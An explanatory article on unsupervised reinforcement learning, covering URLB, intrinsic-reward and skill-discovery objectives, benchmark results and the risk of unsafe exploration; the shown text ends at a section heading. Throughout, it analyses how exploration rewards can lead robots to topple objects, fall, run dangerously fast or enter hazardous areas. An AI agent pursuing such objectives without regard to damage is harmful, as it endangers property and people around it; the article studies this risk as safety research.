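# Unsupervised reinforcement learning and the risk of unsafe exploration

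## What does it mean to train an agent without a task reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it a high score. The score normally measures progress on a task that somebody wants done. In unsupervised reinforcement learning, the program first trains for a long period without a task, earning its score by exploring, for example by reaching situations it has rarely met. Its designers give it a task only afterwards. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the best-known benchmark for this kind of training, warned that such programs may come to act against human intent and harm themselves or their surroundings.

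### States, actions and rewards

A program controls a wheeled robot that cleans an office. The program is the *agent*, and whatever it interacts with is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent reads the *state* (where the robot stands, how full the battery is, what is in front of it) and picks an *action*, such as a burst of power to the left wheel, which changes the state. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, and learning means changing that policy.

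What drives the change is the *reward*, a number that arrives at each step. Suppose the robot receives 1 when it reaches a spill and 0 the rest of the time. The agent does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example with γ at 0.99. A reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is fifteen steps away, and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away. The cleaning robot therefore learns the shorter route to the spill, even without being told to be quick. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ at 0.95 and ten steps per second, the agent looks roughly two seconds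 ahead, and a consequence an hour away adds almost nothing to the sum.

An untrained agent does not know which actions lead to reward, so it has to try some, which is called *exploration*. A common method is to take the action that looks best most of the time and a random one occasionally. In ordinary reinforcement learning, exploration helps the agent learn to do its task better. For example, a robot tries an unusual route because it may be quicker.

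### Task reward and intrinsic reward

The reward of 1 for reaching a spill is a *task reward*. It comes from outside the agent and measures how well the agent does the job its designers have in mind. Papers usually call it extrinsic reward. The agent computes an *intrinsic reward* from its own experience, without reference to a job. For example, the reward might be high in a part of the office where the robot has seldom been and fall a little with every visit. The rule that turns experience into intrinsic reward is the *exploration objective*, which designers also have to choose.

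The line between extrinsic and intrinsic reward is less clear than the names suggest. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, objected to the usual view that reward comes from outside the agent. An animal's own nervous system produces its reward signal, whether the reward is for food or curiosity, and an outside event can trigger an intrinsic reward just because it is unexpected. He concluded that rewards lie on a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic. Judging safety requires only a rougher distinction, based on whether anyone tied the reward to a task they wanted done.

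An agent trained without a task reward still has an objective. The learning algorithm works in the same way whatever the reward stands for, and Barto builds his whole account on this point. If the reward favours rarely visited places and the store cupboard is the least-visited place in the office, the policy that gets the robot into the cupboard earns the highest return. Training pushes towards that policy as hard as it would push towards a spill under a task reward. The robot learns competent behaviour aimed at something no person asked for, rather than staying idle or wandering at random.

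### Pretraining, then fine-tuning

Unsupervised reinforcement learning normally has two phases. The first, *pretraining*, has no task reward. Laskin and colleagues describe it as a loop. The agent observes the state, its policy proposes an action, and the program adds a little random noise to the action before carrying it out. The agent stores what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. It then draws a batch of these records from memory, computes their intrinsic reward, and uses the result to adjust two neural networks, the policy and one that estimates the return. In their benchmark, the loop runs for up to two million steps.

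In *fine-tuning*, the designers choose a *downstream task*, which the agent has not seen before. They copy the pretrained networks, clear the first phase's records from memory, and run the loop again with the task reward for only 100,000 steps. They start each new task from the same pretrained networks, so the agent begins with whatever habits the exploration objective produced. Fine-tuning may overwrite those habits, but it has only a twentieth as many steps as pretraining.

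One reason to train an agent without a task reward is that good task rewards are hard to write. Murphy describes several ways they go wrong. A reward may be *sparse*, meaning zero in nearly every state, so a robot that has never come across a spill has nothing to learn from. Designers can add hints, but these can mislead: a soccer-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. The reward may also simply be wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and could earn that reward by disabling its own vision.

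Each new job also needs a new reward, and usually a new round of training. Reinforcement learning had mastered Go and Atari games by 2021, but Laskin and colleagues complained that the resulting agents could do only the task they had trained for. Researchers in computer vision and language processing had got around this problem by first training a large model on images or text without human labels, after which the model could learn particular tasks from few examples. Unsupervised reinforcement learning is an attempt to do the same for agents that act, by giving them one long pretraining without a task so that they can later adapt to many tasks with little further training.

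The analogy with pretraining in vision and language has a limit that matters for safety. Laskin and colleagues note that pretraining in those fields teaches a model to represent its data. An agent also has to learn behaviour, and it gathers its data by acting. A model can't damage a text corpus by training on it, but a robot that pretrains in a real office has to drive around the office and could break things there.

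### From artificial curiosity to deep networks

The idea predates its name. Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first such system to 1990. It contained a *world model*, a network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and it rewarded the controller in proportion to the model's errors. *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (Schmidhuber, 1991) presented this as a form of curiosity that includes boredom. As the model learns from its errors, they shrink, the reward disappears, and the controller moves on.

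A controller that is rewarded for prediction errors will stay forever in the random parts of an environment, where its predictions never improve. A second paper from the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), therefore rewarded changes in how reliable the model's predictions were. Its "curiosity goal" is the discounted sum of those future changes, which is the return from above with the change in reliability as the reward. The program could also add an ordinary external reward to the curiosity term. In a small artificial world of 100 states whose reactions were partly random, the world model's error fell up to ten times faster than under random search, because the curious agent soon concentrated on the states where there was still something to learn. Barto quotes another remark of Schmidhuber's from 1991 about curiosity and ordinary goals: "There is no need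 for devising a separate system."

In the 2000s, Barto and his colleagues took a somewhat different approach. They wanted agents to build up reusable skills, because they thought controlling the environment mattered more than predicting it. Researchers later carried both approaches into deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks for the policy and the estimate of return. Laskin and colleagues date the first work on unsupervised deep reinforcement learning to shortly after DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen image, and they say progress accelerated in the year before their own paper. They created their benchmark because many methods had followed and nobody could compare them, since every group trained and tested differently.

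### What the URLB authors warned about

The warning is three sentences long and appears near the end of the URLB paper, under the heading "Potential negative impacts". It combines three claims that need different kinds of support.

Because pretraining involves no task reward, the agents may develop policies that do not match what people want. An exploration objective that rewards unfamiliar places rewards a robot for entering the server cabinet as well as for reaching the far corner of the office, so only chance or a physical barrier would keep the pretrained robot out of the cabinet. A task reward does not guarantee good behaviour either. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that receives reward only for moving a box across a room, and they expect it to knock over a vase in its path. The missing task reward therefore cannot be the whole explanation of a mismatch with human intent, and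 showing that it makes matters worse would require comparing agents trained with and without a task reward.

The next claim is that robots trained in this way can inadvertently harm themselves or their environment as they become more capable. "Inadvertently" seems right because the damage would be a by-product of getting somewhere new. This claim does not follow from the point about intent. A robot can ignore what its owners wanted without hurting anybody, for example by circling the lift lobby all night, and it can scrape the paint while cleaning exactly as intended.

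Laskin and colleagues suggest keeping exploration within a broad set of human preferences, such as "explore without harming the environment". They call this a direction for future research and offer no method. Somebody would have to convey to the agent what counts as harm, but pretraining was attractive because it needed no outside input. A list of forbidden acts is also unlikely to be complete. Amodei and colleagues doubt that designers can identify and penalise every disruptive thing a robot might do in a room, even when the robot has a definite task.

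None of the three claims is based on an experiment in the URLB paper. The paper measures how well agents perform tasks in simulation after pretraining, but not what damage they cause during pretraining.

### Harm during training and harm after it

Part of this worry was known well before 2021 as *safe exploration*, which Amodei and colleagues define as the problem of ensuring that exploratory actions do not lead to negative or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh the long-term value of exploring. The definition allows some damage. Their cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. A failed experiment in an Atari game at worst lowers the score, whereas a robot helicopter can hit the ground. Engineers often hand-code protections against such dangers, such as a fixed routine that takes over whenever the helicopter flies too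 low. This works as long as the dangers are few and the designers know all of them in advance.

Amodei and colleagues remark that exploration that follows a coherent plan over a long period may do more harm than random moves. This bears directly on unsupervised pretraining. A robot that moves at random will seldom get through a door, along a corridor and down a flight of stairs, but one whose policy has trained for two million steps on reaching new places might.

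"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classifies accidents by their cause, and its classification fits the unsupervised case less well. It places safe exploration among the cases where the designers specified the right objective and the trouble comes from what the agent has not yet learned, so an agent with perfect knowledge would behave properly. That need not hold when exploration is itself the objective. If an agent is rewarded for reaching rarely visited states, and a smashed vase is one of them, smashing it stays rewarding however well the agent understands the consequences. Pretraining of this kind can be unsafe both because the agent lacks knowledge and because its objective is badly chosen.

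It also matters when the harm occurs. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments for safety problems, describes safe exploration as respecting safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation. An agent can meet one of these requirements without the other. A robot could ruin several mops and an outlet in training and end up with a careful policy. Another could do all its pretraining in a simulator, where it can break nothing real, and learn to topple furniture because doing so reliably produced new states. Amodei and colleagues favour simulation because it reduces the opportunities for catastrophe, but they expect that some real-world exploration will probably always be necessary, since no simulator captures every complex situation. Fine-tuning on a physical robot would be such a case, because the agent is still learning and starts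 with habits it acquired before it was given a task.

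## What do exploration objectives reward?

The URLB code contains eight unsupervised algorithms, which Laskin and colleagues kept identical except for the intrinsic reward. If two of the resulting agents behave differently, the cause is the reward formula or chance. The formulas fall into three families. Knowledge-based methods reward the agent where its predictions fail, data-based methods reward it for visiting states evenly, and competence-based methods reward it for learning skills that an observer could tell apart.

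In the formulas below, s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Most methods use a neural network to turn the state into a short list of numbers, the *encoding* φ(s). The distance between two encodings, ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖, measures how different s and s′ are. Encodings matter most for agents that take camera images as input, since two pictures of the same room can differ in thousands of pixels.

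### Prediction error and disagreement

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), is a deep-learning relative of Schmidhuber's curious controllers. A *forward model* g takes the encoded state and the action and predicts the encoding of the next state. The reward is proportional to the squared error:

r ∝ ‖g(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖²

The error works as a rough sign of novelty and fades as the model learns.

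The encoding comes from another network, the *inverse model*, which has to infer the agent's action from φ(s) and φ(s′). Rain on the office window does not help predict that action, so training does not push the encoder to represent it. According to the survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022), an ICM agent will therefore get no reward for reaching inherently unpredictable states. But Laskin and colleagues count ICM among the methods vulnerable to the noisy-television trap, the attraction to randomness that Schmidhuber tried to remove in 1991. Either way, the inverse model filters out what the agent cannot affect, but the encoding probably still includes breakage that the agent causes.

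Random Network Distillation (RND) does without a model of the environment. It starts with a network f whose weights are random and never change, and trains a second network g to reproduce f's output for each input x:

r ∝ ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The output of f has no meaning, but it is useful because g learns to match it on familiar inputs and still fails to match it on new ones.

Disagreement, the remaining knowledge-based method in URLB, trains several forward models (five in the benchmark) and uses the variance of their predictions as the reward. The predictions differ where the models have little data. Unlike prediction error, this reward disappears when the outcome is random but well sampled, as with a coin tossed many times. Every model then predicts the same average, even though each is still wrong about the next toss.

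All three methods push the agent towards events whose outcome it has not yet learned. If the office robot tips over a vase for the first time, a model trained on an intact office predicts the result badly, so the reward is high. The reward may be equally high when the robot opens an unfamiliar drawer, because it depends only on the size of the error. Once the robot has learned how vases fall, it gains little from toppling a similar one, but breaking a glass door would still be new. URLB's version of ICM reduces the reward for large errors by using ln(r + 1), where r is the raw error, so an error of 99 earns only twice as much as an error of 9.

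### State entropy and even coverage

Data-based methods aim for high *state entropy*, a measure of how evenly the agent's visits are spread over possible situations. If p(s) is the share of visits that go to state s, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(s) ln p(s)

If a robot in a four-room office spends a quarter of its time in each room, the entropy of its distribution over rooms is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it spends 97% of its time in one room and 1% in each of the others, the entropy is about 0.17. An objective that maximises this entropy therefore rewards the robot for spending a quarter of its time in each room, even if one is a server room, regardless of what the people who work there would prefer.

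Rooms can be counted, but a robot's exact joint angles and speeds almost never repeat, so there is nothing to tally. Active Pre-Training (APT) gets round this by measuring distances. It draws a random batch of remembered states, finds the nearest neighbours of the current state (twelve of them in URLB) and adds up the logarithms of their distances:

r ∝ Σⱼ ln ‖φ(s) − φ(sⱼ)‖

The agent gets more reward for a state with distant neighbours, because such a state lies in a rarely visited region. ProtoRL uses the same formula, but it first groups the agent's memory into clusters and measures distances to the cluster centres, called *prototypes*. URLB uses 512 prototypes, which summarise the whole memory, whereas APT bases its estimate on one random batch.

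The encoding determines which states count as far apart, and a robot can reach many new states without going anywhere. In *METRA*, Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023) warn that pure exploration methods can get stuck finding new combinations of joint angles forever. In their tests, such methods failed to cover the state space of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot with a 29-dimensional state. On a physical robot, the unusual poses would include joints at their limits and the body lying on its back. An entropy reward gives the robot as much reason to seek these poses as to enter an unexplored corridor, if the encoding separates them as widely.

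A more recent objective changes what has to be evenly spread. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, observe that the older rewards keep moving during training. A region becomes familiar, its reward falls, and the policy leaves for somewhere else. The agent's memory may then hold visits to every room while the policy at the end of training goes to only one. Their method, ROVER, scores the policy itself by its *discounted occupancy* d(s), the share of time it spends in each state when later steps count for less. In a world with finitely many states, ROVER minimises

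J = Σ d(s)²

For the four-room office, J is 0.25 when occupancy is even and about 0.94 for the robot that spends 97% of its time in one room. With N states, J equals the squared distance from perfectly even occupancy plus a constant, 1/N. Minimising J therefore brings the policy as close to even coverage as the environment permits, without a specified target. In larger worlds, ROVER learns an encoding and penalises time spent in states that resemble each other.

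To compute the occupancy, ROVER needs a learned model of how the environment responds. For an action unlike any in its data, the model's prediction is close to zero. Because ROVER minimises its objective, J, such a prediction would make the unfamiliar action appear to add nothing to J. Pratticò and colleagues therefore route these predictions to an imaginary *sink state*, which adds ε²m² to J, where m is the share of occupancy that ends up in the sink. A large ε keeps the policy near familiar states, and a small one lets it move away from them quickly. The sink represents missing data and not danger, so it adds no penalty for a thoroughly explored staircase, even though ε resembles a safety setting.

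In grid worlds made of rooms and corridors, ROVER reached full coverage with fewer samples than RND, APT and several other methods. Its finished policy could cover the whole world again with about a tenth of the samples. Pratticò and colleagues built these worlds to expose the weakness they had described, and they tested only discrete actions in simple environments, so it is unknown how ROVER would behave on a robot. Its success would also have a safety drawback. A policy that covers all reachable states evenly keeps returning to the hazardous ones for as long as it runs, whereas a prediction-error reward stops encouraging visits to a hazard once the agent has learned to predict it.

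### Skills that a classifier can tell apart

Competence-based methods train one policy to perform many behaviours. The policy receives a code z along with the state, and each value of z selects a *skill*. The training objective is the *mutual information* between states and skills, which is the amount of uncertainty about z that an observer loses by seeing the state:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S)

H(Z) is the observer's uncertainty about the code before looking, and H(Z|S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The program draws the codes at random with equal probability, which fixes H(Z) at its maximum. The agent can therefore change only H(Z|S), which it reduces by making its skills easier to recognise.

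DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", turns this into a reward with the help of a *discriminator*, a classifier that sees the state and estimates the probability q(z|s) that skill z produced it. The reward is

r = ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing that skill in the first place. With four equally likely skills, p(z) is 0.25. Suppose that skill 2 makes the robot walk to the left, and that the discriminator looks at the state and gives skill 2 a probability of 0.9. The reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.25, or about 1.28. Now suppose that skill 2 makes the robot fall over to the left and that the discriminator is just as confident. The reward is again 1.28. It would be 0 if the discriminator could only guess, and it can never exceed ln 4, about 1.39.

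Falling could even earn more reward than setting off to the left, which takes the robot through places that its other skills also reach. Lying on its left side may be a pose that no other skill produces. If that raises the discriminator's probability to 0.99, the reward goes up by about 0.1 at every step, and training will favour the fall.

DIAYN often produces little movement. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, explain that mutual information does not change when the differences between states are scaled up or down. Four slightly different leg positions can satisfy the objective as fully as four long walks, and they are easier to learn. As a result, DIAYN with continuous skill codes learned to pose in place in the Ant simulation. Researchers can make it travel by showing the discriminator only the robot's horizontal position, but then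 a person is choosing which differences count.

APS, another competence-based method in URLB, splits the mutual information the other way round, as H(S) − H(S|Z). Its reward is APT's entropy reward plus ln q(s|z), an estimate of how typical the state is of the current skill. The entropy reward encourages the agent to explore, but Park and colleagues found that such a signal was still not enough to produce large, consistent movements.

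A robot that holds poses in place is fairly reassuring for safety, but people who wanted pretraining to produce walking and running saw this behavior as a defect. Researchers designed the next group of objectives to remove it.

### Distance travelled

Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), the remedy in the same 2022 paper, treats the skill code z as a direction and rewards the agent for moving that way in the encoding:

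r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz

The raised T marks a dot product, a number that grows with the length of the movement and with how closely it points along z. With this formula alone, the encoder could raise the reward by scaling up its outputs, without any change in the robot's behavior. LSD therefore requires that two encodings never lie further apart than the states themselves: ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. Under this constraint, a higher reward requires a larger change in the actual state.

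Ordinary distance treats every part of the state alike. A robot arm can change the state enough by waving its gripper about, so an arm trained with LSD ignored the object on the table in front of it. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2023) replaced ordinary distance with one based on −ln p(s′|s), where p(s′|s) is the probability of that transition under the current skills. For example, a transition that happens half the time has a length of 0.69, and one that happens once in a thousand tries has a length of 6.9. As the agent masters easy movements, they become shorter and earn less reward. The arm learned to push the object around without being told that the object mattered. The change also increases the reward for rare effects on the surroundings, and breaking something is usually rare before the agent has practised it.

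METRA defines the distance between two states as the fewest steps in which any policy could get from one to the other. It uses the same reward formula as LSD, with the constraint that a single step can change the encoding by at most 1. Measuring distance in steps lets METRA work from camera images, where distances between pixels mean little. Park and colleagues used it to obtain the first varied walking and running behaviours learned from images on simulated four-legged and humanoid robots.

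The preference for speed follows from adding up the rewards. If discounting is left aside, the intermediate terms cancel over an episode of T steps, and the total is

(φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))ᵀz

METRA's total reward for an episode therefore depends only on the start and end states. If z has length 1, the total cannot exceed the number of steps in the fastest route between them. In a 200-step episode, a robot that walks slowly to a point it could have reached in 50 steps earns at most 50, while one that runs in one direction at full speed throughout can earn up to 200. Every step spent slowing down, looking around or placing a foot carefully lowers the maximum reward. LSD has the same bias in a locomotion task, because a robot covers the most ground in a fixed time by accelerating as hard as it can.

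Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, measured this on a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot. For each method they ran 1,000 trajectories with randomly drawn skills and recorded the robot's average speed. Nearly all the LSD and METRA skills were fast, even when z was short. They call the movements "overly aggressive high-velocity motions" and say that most robot hardware could not run them. When sent to a target, the LSD robot repeatedly overshot it. Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, also write that METRA "strongly prefers fast-moving skills". Both groups were promoting rival methods of their own, but the algebra predicts the same result.

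"Constrained Skill Discovery" addresses this by making the length of z matter as well as its direction. The reward is highest when the robot's movement in the encoding matches z exactly, so a short z rewards a small movement, and overshooting lowers the reward. The robot learned slow and fast skills. Using the learned policy, a real ANYmal walked to two targets in turn and stopped at each.

The new formula was only part of the reason the robot behaved well. Atanassov and colleagues also added conventional rewards for saving energy, moving smoothly and keeping the body level, and penalties for unwanted contact, to steer the robot away from motions that could damage it. They say these terms are needed only for smoother and better-looking motion, and report that the robot learns diverse skills without them. But they also concede that their constraint would allow every skill to cover a very large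 real distance. The added terms prevented this by making standing still more rewarding than violent movement, so the robot's gentleness apparently did depend on them.

The objectives of 2025 and 2026 build on this group. Periodic Skill Discovery rewards rhythm. It arranges the encodings on a circle and asks the robot to go once round in 2L steps, where L is a number chosen for each episode. The reward is

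r = exp(−κΔ²)

where κ is a positive constant and Δ is the gap between the robot's actual step along the circle and the ideal one. With L = 10, a full cycle takes 20 steps, and the ideal step has a length of about 1.56. A longer step earns nothing extra, so the direct incentive to run flat out is gone. But training also widens the range of L whenever the robot copes well with the current limits. It therefore keeps looking for the quickest rhythm the body can manage, as well as the slowest.

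*Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) keeps METRA's reward and addresses two other problems. First, the encoding changes during training, so the same code z can stand for different behaviours at different times, and old records in the agent's memory end up with the wrong label. GenDa, the paper's method, relabels these records using the current encoding. Second, a METRA policy trained from one starting point behaved differently under the same code when it started elsewhere. GenDa hides information about absolute position from the policy so that skills carry over. Both changes make a skill code a more reliable label for a behaviour, which would help anyone who wanted to inspect skills before using them. Because the reward is unchanged, it presumably still favours speed.

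### Adding harm to the formula

These rewards are all computed from states, actions, skill codes and the outputs of networks trained on them, none of which marks a state as harmful. Some damage still lowers the reward. A robot that breaks its leg early in an episode can't visit new places or travel far for the rest of it, so the agent has an indirect reason to avoid injuries that stop it moving. That incentive lasts only until the simulator resets the robot, and it doesn't protect the vase or a person in the corridor.

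Exploration objectives account for harm only if someone builds that in. In the four-skill example, a designer could subtract 0.5 whenever the robot is on the floor. Walking left would still earn 1.28, but falling left would earn 0.78. The designer would have to decide that falling is bad and supply a way to detect it. One URLB method, SMM, already has a reward term that could include such a judgement. The term is ln p*(s), where p* is a target distribution over states, and a designer could give hazardous states a low target probability. A uniform target gives them the same probability as every other state.

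Other work adds human judgements to the newer objectives. Yang (2025), in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, describes a simulated cheetah that learned to roll in all directions because rolling made its skills more diverse. Yang uses large pretrained models to score how desirable each state is, then multiplies the skill reward by that score. The 2023 work on controllability had proved that any non-negative function can replace distance in an LSD-style objective. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) uses a network trained to recognise desirable movements as that function. Undesirable movements then have a short length, so the agent gains little by making them.

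*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) adds a term for human preferences, weighted by α. With a negative α, the method found skills that went against human values. The paper recommends that future applications keep α positive.

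## What do the benchmarks measure, and what do they leave out?

Researchers choose between exploration objectives mostly by benchmark scores. Since URLB established the practice in 2021, the usual score has been how well an agent performs a task after brief training on it. URLB's protocol determines what a good score means and which kinds of behaviour cannot affect the score.

### The URLB protocol

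URLB uses three simulated bodies from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of physics simulations. Walker is a two-legged figure that can move only in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways. Quadruped has four legs and moves in three dimensions. Jaco is a robot arm with six joints and a three-fingered gripper. The bodies differ a good deal in complexity. Walker's state has 24 numbers and Quadruped's has 78, according to *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (2025). It is one of several recent papers that still use these tests.

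Each body has four downstream tasks. Walker has to stand, walk, run and flip, while Quadruped has to stand, walk, run and jump. Jaco has to reach targets at the top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right.

Laskin and colleagues pretrain agents on each body with each of their eight algorithms. When the agent reads the state directly, the shared optimiser is DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous movements. When it sees only camera images, the optimiser is a related algorithm called DrQ-v2. They save a copy of the agent after 100,000, 500,000, one million and two million steps, and fine-tune each copy on each task for 100,000 steps. Because luck affects the outcome, they repeat everything with ten *seeds*, runs that differ only in their random numbers. Two kinds of input, twelve tasks, eight algorithms, four copies and ten seeds make 7,680 experiments.

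The score is the pretrained agent's return after fine-tuning, divided by the return of a reference agent trained on only that task for two million steps. If the reference agent gets a return of 900 and the pretrained agent gets 450, the score is 50%. Laskin and colleagues count the benchmark as solved when agents get close to 100%. They also compare each result with an agent that starts from random network weights and gets the same 100,000 steps on the task, which shows whether pretraining helped.

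### The results in 2021

None of the eight algorithms solved the benchmark, and the best reached between 40 and 70%. When agents read the state directly, those that started from random weights were competitive with most of the pretrained ones. Pretraining was more useful when agents worked from camera images, but most algorithms scored 20 to 50% lower with images than with states.

Laskin and colleagues compared 18 combinations of algorithm family, body and input, and in 9 of them performance stayed level or got worse as pretraining went on. They call this "potentially the biggest drawback" of the methods they tested. For example, the skill-learning algorithm APS had an average return across Jaco's four targets of about 165 after 100,000 steps of pretraining, but about 84 after two million. That was lower than the average of about 100 for an arm with no pretraining. Longer pretraining did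 help the Disagreement algorithm on Quadruped's running task, where its return rose from 198 to 461 over the same period, compared with 157 without pretraining.

### Higher scores since then

Later methods have closed most of this gap. *EUCLID* (2022) reported an average score of 104.0% from states. Scores can exceed 100% because they are measured against a DDPG agent given a fixed amount of training, not against the best possible performance. EUCLID learns a model of the environment's dynamics during pretraining and plans with it during fine-tuning.

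A year later, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, reached 93.59% from camera images, where Disagreement had scored 39.0%. They attribute the earlier results to URLB's pretraining, which shaped every network to serve the intrinsic reward and so gave the agent little it could use in fine-tuning, when the reward changed. A world model's predictions remain valid when the task changes, and with one, longer pretraining improved the results of all three algorithm families.

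Plan2Explore, an existing method that explores with a world model, scored 76.59%. Rajeswar and colleagues raised this to 83.07% by being more selective about which pretrained networks to keep. They always discarded the estimate of return, and for the Jaco arm they discarded the policy as well. They argue that a policy that keeps driving the arm far from its starting position may miss the target and make adaptation harder. A new planner brought the score to 88.86%, and a different exploration objective added the last five points. A high URLB score therefore depends heavily on the fine-tuning method, and the Jaco results come from agents that no longer used their exploratory policy.

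### Scoring the data instead of the policy

URLB evaluates pretraining by the agent it produces, while *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) evaluates it by the experience the agent collects. In the paper's framework, ExORL, one of URLB's eight algorithms or a program that acts at random first collects a million steps without a task. The researchers then label each step with the reward it would have earned on some task. Finally, a new agent learns the task from these records without acting in the environment, which is called *offline reinforcement learning*.

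On Walker, data that ProtoRL had collected without a task led to returns 106% higher than data from an agent that was learning to stand, averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping. The standing agent's data was good for learning to stand but poor for the other tasks. Performance kept rising as the collection grew from 100,000 steps to ten million, although the gains on running were levelling off by then. Together with the URLB results, this suggests that a pretrained policy can become a worse starting point while the experience it gathers becomes more useful.

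Yarats and colleagues also mixed the two kinds of data. Agents trained on a mix with only 25% task-free data did nearly as well on new tasks as agents trained on task-free data alone, which suggests that less task-free exploration may be enough.

Jaco was again the exception, because data from random actions gave better results than data from any of the eight exploration algorithms. Yarats and colleagues attributed this to "over-exploration", in which the algorithms moved the arm outside its workspace, where there was no reward, while random actions kept the hand near its starting position. In a factory, the region outside the workspace might contain a wall or a person. The algorithms' movements lowered the score only because the targets happened to be inside the workspace, and would probably have raised it if the targets had been outside.

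### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use URLB's three bodies. *AMPED* (2025) tests on all three, and *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests on those three and a simulated cheetah. But because methods now score close to the reference agent, other researchers have moved to larger or less physical worlds.

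*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of exploration objectives. It tests 24 of them in the same world-model agent, on 25 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite and on Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials and crafts tools. In one test, called *zero-shot*, the agent learns the task entirely inside its world model and is scored before it has tried the task in the environment. On the control tasks, many objectives did as well as training with the task reward. In Craftax, the best reached 51% after five million steps of exploration, and many of the entropy and skill-learning objectives gave no benefit.

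Keller and colleagues also let the agents practise the task. After 500,000 steps of practice in Craftax, the best agent scored 15.8, while one trained from scratch scored 5.9 and would have needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. The best objective in this test was Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the whole of training. A moderate amount of extra training inside the world model improved zero-shot performance in Craftax but made the agents adapt less well afterwards, so which agent looks better can depend on whether they are scored before or after practice.

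*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) uses grid worlds from two collections of a million tasks, where each task is a combination of goals, rules and starting objects. It measures how well a pretrained policy explores an unfamiliar world, adapts with little experience, and serves as a starting point for longer training.

Other recent work measures coverage. In the ROVER tests, Pratticò and colleagues measured both coverage and transfer to new goals. Park and colleagues compared GenDa with earlier skill-learning methods by how many states or tasks the skills reached. Coverage at least describes the behaviour of the exploring policy itself, unlike a score after fine-tuning.

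### What the scores leave out

Laskin and colleagues measure performance after so little task training because they assume that agents have access to "unlimited reward-free environment interactions" beforehand. This is reasonable in a simulator, where another million steps take only computing time. For a physical robot, the same assumption would mean ignoring the wear, falls and collisions from two million steps.

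URLB has no *cost signal*, a number separate from the reward that marks harmful or forbidden states. It also doesn't count falls or collisions, or record contact forces. Suppose two exploration objectives each produce a Walker that runs at 80% of the reference level after fine-tuning, but one Walker fell 200 times during pretraining and the other fell 20,000 times. URLB would give them the same score. If the second had learned slightly more from its falls and reached 85%, it would rank higher.

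The task rewards indirectly penalize some of this, since a Walker on its back earns little reward in the standing task. But these rewards apply only once fine-tuning begins, and in the flipping task, a habit of throwing the body around might even help.

URLB's fixed-length episodes remove a safeguard that older environments had more or less by accident. In OpenAI Gym, an earlier collection of test environments, locomotion episodes end when the robot falls over. The agent can then earn nothing more in that episode, so if its reward is positive, it has a reason to stay upright, even if the reward is intrinsic. Laskin and colleagues see this as information about the task leaking into the environment. In URLB, an agent can keep earning intrinsic reward after it falls. The researchers suspect that when an algorithm learns only a few skills, the easiest ones to tell apart are different ways of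 lying on the ground. They offer this as a reason why skill-learning methods scored badly, but they did not measure how often it happened.

Ending an episode when the agent falls tells it something about what people want, which spoils a test of whether it can explore without outside help. This is rather encouraging for safety, though. If this happens in Gym, a single rule about when to stop was enough to discourage one type of damage.

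Coverage scores can penalize caution. If a robot stays out of the server room in a four-room office and visits the other three rooms, its coverage is 75%, while a robot that also enters the server room gets 100%. A fairer measure would leave forbidden states out of the total, but someone would have to mark them first.

As methods have improved, scores have also come to depend less on how the agent behaved while exploring. ExORL keeps only the data from exploration. Rajeswar and colleagues drop the exploratory policy for Jaco, and Keller and colleagues keep the world model and the records but train a new policy for each task. This could make the final agent safer, because it does not inherit the exploratory policy's behavior. But it does not reduce harm during pretraining, and it makes such harm even less likely to affect the published result.

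### Benchmarks that record harm

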